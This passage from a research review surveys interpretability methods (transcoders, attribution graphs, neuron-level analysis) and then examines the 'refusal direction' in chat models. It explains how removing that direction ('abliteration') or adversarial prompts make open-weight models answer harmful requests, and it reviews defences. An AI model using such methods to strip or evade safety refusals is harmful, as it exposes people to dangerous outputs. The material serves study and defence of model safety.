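Here *ŷ* is the reconstructed MLP output at layer *ℓ*, and *a* contains the latent activations at each layer up to *ℓ*. On the same prompt, the average path length from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with transcoders at once, its most likely next token stayed the same in about half of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded easy tokens.

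To study a single text, they fix the attention scores and normalisation at the values the original model computed, and add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes", so that the corrected network gives exactly the original output. They then draw its latents as an attribution graph. The edges are contributions of the kind Dunefsky and colleagues had defined, and the weak ones are pruned. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents for writing each word's first letter, and from those to a latent for "DAG".

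According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode later collaborated to replicate and extend this work.

### Does the same output mean the same mechanism?

A transcoder is trained to match an MLP layer's output. Different calculations can give the same output, so a good match doesn't show that a circuit in the transcoder is also a circuit in the model. The exact match in an attribution graph is even weaker evidence, because the error nodes guarantee it.

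Sometimes the error nodes hide the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

The method also takes attention scores as given, so its graphs don't explain why attention picks out a particular word. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not how attention picked out the word that had followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph led back to the letter B but didn't show how the model identified it as the right answer.

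The fixed weights, which were the main reason for using transcoders, have a problem of their own. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. A large weight of that kind has no effect on anything the model does. For a latent that prompts the model to name a game, many of the largest weights led to latents with no clear connection to games. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight *V_ij* by a measure of how often the two latents are active together:

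$$V_{ij}^{\text{adjusted}} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

Many more of the top connections then made sense. But the adjusted weight depends on the texts used to compute the averages, so it is no longer fixed by the weights alone. It also misses inhibition, because if one latent reliably keeps another off, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero.

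The best check is to change a latent in the original model and see whether the effects match the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first latent from the model. When they compared whole patterns of change one layer after an intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Short paths in the graph are therefore more reliable than long ones, but researchers still have to test even short paths by intervention.

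Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps of a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a tiny network built by hand to compute whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any latents in the second layer, because its first-layer latents wrote the second layer's output directly. The sparsity penalty favors this because it increases less when an active latent writes to one more layer than when another latent activates. The example has only 16 possible inputs, so a shortcut is unusually easy to learn. But in Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, whereas with separate transcoders for each layer they were spread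 fairly evenly. The evidence from real models is preliminary, because nobody knows their true circuits.

The greater-than task offers a partial check on transcoders, since Hanna and colleagues had already studied the neurons involved. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents on GPT-2 small. They found relevant latents on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", including some that activate before the larger numbers in a list. The neurons favour years above the starting year, whatever it is, but several of the latents behaved differently. The most influential latent for the answer 18 favoured high numbers in general, and could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 06 to 14. Part of the difference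 may come from choosing latents on a single prompt, but the transcoder may also split one general comparison into many narrow ones.

### Are neurons such poor units after all?

Several of these difficulties, though not the one with attention, come from studying a substitute for the MLP layer. Researchers accepted them because they thought the layer's own neurons were uninterpretable. The attribution formula also works for neurons, since a neuron reads the residual stream through fixed weights and writes a fixed vector back to it. Ameisen and colleagues note that one can build their graphs from neurons. Transcoders had the advantage that few latents are active at once and people can tell what they mean.

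Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, questioned that advantage. They used a set of incomplete sentences such as "The parents", after which Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". For each candidate circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

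where *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb form. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. They also checked that averaging the circuit itself removed the preference.

Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of an MLP layer's output as its neurons, although each entry mixes many neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. This suggests that neurons did poorly in earlier work partly because of how researchers selected them.

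Arora and colleagues then repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that Anthropic had found in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activity of one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. Still, the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

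In October 2026, Cammarata broadened the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the field misread its early examples of superposition. Cammarata had helped find some of these in an image network called InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that 99–100 percent of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in newer versions with improved architecture but the same size and training data, compared with almost none in the original.

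For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, because modern neurons can produce both. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these positive and negative halves had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2–4 percent remained unexplained. Many responses that seemed unrelated were extensions of an earlier one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job.

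Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested this more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small MLP networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. The study also used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection of text.

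Random text is a fairly easy comparison because most of it is unrelated to the neuron's subject. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that the descriptions are most accurate for strong activations.

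Two weeks later, Anthropic published related work that focused on what neurons contribute instead of what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. One Llama neuron adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Older studies would have called it polysemantic because it fires in unrelated contexts, but it makes the same contribution in both. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented related concepts.

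In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in retrained models.

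### How far the neuron results reach

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model and leaves out that model's shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that, with the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. It also measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

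Those neurons support all of the model's predictions, whereas the 200 or so in Arora's circuit support one grammatical choice, so the two results are compatible. But given the larger numbers, a complete account of a big model looks no closer. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted between experts. They have not yet run that check on Goodfire's model.

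Another objection concerns the texts researchers use to test neurons. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that mechanistic interpretability was supposed to help explain, and perhaps anticipate, harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Good average results on ordinary text do not show that neurons remain readable in those situations. Weak activations are a particular concern because a neuron that is unimportant on most texts may matter on a rare one.

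In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The circuits are part of the model itself, so studying them avoids the approximation error of a transcoder. However, developers would have to train such a model from scratch, so the method does not directly explain the models people already use.

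## Refusal as a single direction

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders or transcoders have thousands or millions of units to interpret. Arditi and colleagues avoided this by looking only for whatever controls refusal in a chat model.

### What the claim says

A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. Here the cause is a harmful request, the effect is a refusal, and the proposed mediator is the component of the model's activations along one direction. If the claim is right, changing that component changes whether the model refuses the same request.

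Every layer can read the refusal direction or add to it, so the claim does not place refusal in one part of the network. In a small Qwen model, for example, Arditi and colleagues identified eight attention heads that added to the direction especially strongly. They named the direction for its effect, and acknowledged that it might represent harm, danger or no concept that people have a word for.

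The word "single" could mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that only one such direction exists. The 2024 experiments support the first, weaker reading, and the researchers described their paper as more of an existence proof. But they also wrote that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal, which many readers took to mean that only one such direction exists.

Their argument has four premises:

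1. A model's average activations differ between harmful and harmless requests.
2. Removing that difference stops refusals.
3. Adding it causes refusals.
4. The model's other abilities barely change.

Removing the direction and adding it both test whether the difference in averages has a causal effect on refusal. Checking the model's other abilities matters because a badly damaged model would also stop refusing.

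### Harmful and harmless requests have different averages

For each model, Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones. If the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the difference would be (4, 0). They computed many such differences and kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate requests.

Almost any two collections of text have different average activations, so a difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests need not have anything to do with refusal. The requests also differ in subject matter. And since chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, the averages alone can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

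Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. The activations at the last token of the request grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow a user's message, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Arditi and colleagues had taken their averages from those formatting tokens, so their direction, whose meaning they had left open, probably relates more to refusal than to harmfulness.

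Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* and found that a direction computed from English requests controlled refusal in the others too. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai requests also worked across languages. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, but the models separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, which helps explain why they refuse less reliably in other languages.

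The pattern does not hold in languages where the model rarely refuses. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 14B in three more languages. Before any intervention, the model complied with 5 percent of harmful requests in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. The Belarusian direction worked in most cases, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect on refusal, even in their own languages. Adding the English direction reduced compliance only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik. So the difference between the averages gives a refusal direction only if the model already tends to refuse the harmful requests.

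### Removing the direction stops refusals

The main test used 100 harmful requests and 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models' developers had used different kinds of safety training, so the result does not depend on one method.

Arditi and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. The refusal score was based on whether the answer contained stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This check is crude because it would count gibberish as compliance. For the safety score, a separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answer as harmful or safe. Gibberish would normally be classified as safe, so a fall in both scores is better evidence that the model is complying. The models refused nearly all the requests without intervention, but removing the direction reduced refusals and led the models to give unsafe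 answers.

Other directions can have the same effect. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of by comparing averages, and found whole cones of them. A cone of *N* dimensions contains every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

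where the *b* directions are at right angles to one another and at least one λ is above zero. With *b*₁ = (1, 0) and *b*₂ = (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−1, 0). They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though more of the directions had weak effects as the number of dimensions grew.

A cone could still reflect a single mechanism if all its directions, even perpendicular ones, affected the same thing in later layers. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore looked for directions where removing either one barely changed the other's presence in the activations at any layer. They found several that still affected refusal, although each additional direction had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one.

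This contradicts the stronger reading of the 2024 claim, that only one direction mediates refusal. It is consistent with the weaker reading, since removing the original direction still suppresses refusal. The number of separate mechanisms is less certain, because the researchers optimised all their directions towards the same target answers.

The original experiments also covered only one kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Besides safety refusals, these included refusals of questions with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. With a direction computed from safety refusals removed, the models still declined roughly 30–50 percent of the requests in the non-safety categories.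 A direction averaged over all 11 kinds suppressed refusals much more broadly, so the kinds seem to share a large component. These results limit the 2024 claim to safety refusals but don't contradict it.

### Adding the direction causes refusals

Arditi and colleagues also added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse them, including a request to list three health benefits of yoga. This shows that adding the direction produces refusals. Removing it could show only that refusal depends on it.

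Joad and colleagues found that many different directions have this effect. Pairs of their 11 directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, and a few were nearly orthogonal. They tested each direction on 200 requests, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, adding any of the 11 raised the refusal rate to at least 92 percent for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Some directions made the model stress that it was not human, while others made it object on moral grounds or express confusion.

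An exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left both rates at about 50 percent. When the intervention is strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything, the directions' effects can't differ much. Still, an SAE analysis by Joad and colleagues supports the idea of a common mechanism. They found a small core of latents active across the kinds of refusal, and a longer list specific to one style or subject.

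Some of the differences between directions may come from the prompts. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of harmful requests (safety refusals) with refusals of questions the model cannot answer (knowledge refusals). They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts, each containing a harmful request, an unanswerable question and an answerable version of both. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86 percent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63 percent accuracy. The two kinds became more distinct in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then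 specifies the reason.

Adding a direction can also help show what it represents. Zhao and colleagues gave models a harmless request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which they took as evidence that the model still represented the request as harmless.

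A reader objected that "No" is not a refusal to answer, so the test might undermine the idea that the direction mediates refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes the direction's function, and that the direction may mainly produce words associated with refusing. That explanation weakens their test, since if the direction makes "No" more likely, the answer would stay at "No" whatever the model represented about harm. The change to "Certainly" is more convincing, because a direction that only made refusal words more likely would not produce it.

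### Other abilities barely change

Arditi and colleagues tested each model with and without the direction on standard benchmarks. MMLU covers academic subjects, ARC covers school science, and GSM8K covers arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

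| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores on the first three tests rise or fall slightly, while TruthfulQA scores fall every time. Most of these falls are within the margin of error, but their consistency suggests a real effect. The researchers point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

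Part of the fall in TruthfulQA scores comes from the method used to estimate the direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that could be removed without changing answers to harmless requests. Removing these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40 percent less on average. In Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 55.8 to 51.4, compared with 47.8 for the original direction, which was calculated as a difference between averages. The original direction therefore contained something besides refusal. The premise that removing it barely affects other abilities holds for general knowledge and arithmetic, but is too strong for truthfulness on sensitive subjects.

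### Should the researchers have published it?

The result showed that the refusal training of 2024's open-weight models was shallow enough for anyone who downloaded the weights to undo. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues also found that an adversarial prompt, text designed to get past refusals, suppressed the same direction.

They argued that publishing their work did not substantially change the risk of releasing open models, because people already knew that further training could remove refusals. They conceded that their method was simpler and "marginally lowers the bar". They thought the models of the time posed a fairly low risk of misuse but that this could soon change, so it was important for researchers and policymakers to agree on how weak the existing safeguards were.

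But many more people can use a simple method than a difficult one, and removing refusal this way has since become widespread, as Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *INSEP*. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites the argument that such easy changes pose serious safety risks for open-weight releases. Neither paper measures how much harm has followed, so the evidence that refusal became easier to remove is stronger than the evidence that this caused harm. Publication also gave developers a specific weakness to work on, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so new defences mostly protect future models.

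### Making refusal harder to remove

One defense against abliteration, the common name for removing the refusal direction, is to spread refusal over more of the model. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues suspected that refusal was easy to isolate because models refuse in short, formulaic sentences. They trained three models on longer refusals that introduce the topic, decline and then give an ethical reason. With the refusal direction removed, these models still refused 91–97 percent of harmful requests, compared with 14–21 percent for the ordinary versions. The new training lowered MMLU scores by about 1 point. But the largest model had only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers tested only directions computed from average activations.

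Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tried to disguise the refusal signal instead. This raised the refusal score after removal by only about 2 points on Llama 3 8B. It raised the score by nearly 15 points on Gemma 2 9B, but also reduced that model's usefulness more.

Brugere and colleagues trained models so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. They measure the separation as

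$$d = \frac{(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{Var}_{\text{harmful}} + \text{Var}_{\text{harmless}}},$$

where *p* is the component of an activation along the direction. If the averages are 6 and 2 and both variances are 1, *d* is 8. Moving the averages to 4.5 and 3.5 reduces it to 0.5, which leaves much less of a difference for anyone to find. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so that it has to base its refusals on something else.

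They compared this defence with six published ones on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model does little harm, gives coherent, relevant answers and keeps its general knowledge. The new defence averaged 0.80, the undefended models 0.47 and the other defences between 0.38 and 0.56. Each of the other six did worse than no defence on at least one model. Measuring harm alone would have hidden some of these failures. With Truong's method, Gemma 2 2B produced almost no harmful answers, but only 17 percent of its answers addressed the question.

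Brugere and colleagues designed both the winning defence and the comparison. The simulated attackers used requests that largely overlapped with the defence's training data. The tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the defended model or trains it further on harmful examples, so 0.80 probably overstates how well the defence would perform against a determined attacker.

The separation between harmfulness and refusal suggests other defences. *HARC* (2026) trains a model to couple the two directions, mainly to resist adversarial prompts. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness representation to detect unsafe requests. Their detector performed about as well as a dedicated safety model, and it kept working after the model it monitored was further trained to accept harmful requests. A company that runs its own model could use such a detector, but someone who downloads the weights can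 leave it out.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers can also limit what a model can reveal if it stops refusing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out texts related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8–9 percent of the documents, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. No defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied information.

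Developers may be able to do more than filter training data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and actively suppressed it during the original training. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained on filtered data to catch up with one trained on unfiltered data. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting text it was meant to learn, although this trade-off improved with model size.

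The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks data filtering among the most durable defences, but advises developers to combine it with others. Filtering does not make refusal harder to remove. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. It is also unclear how well filtering can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.
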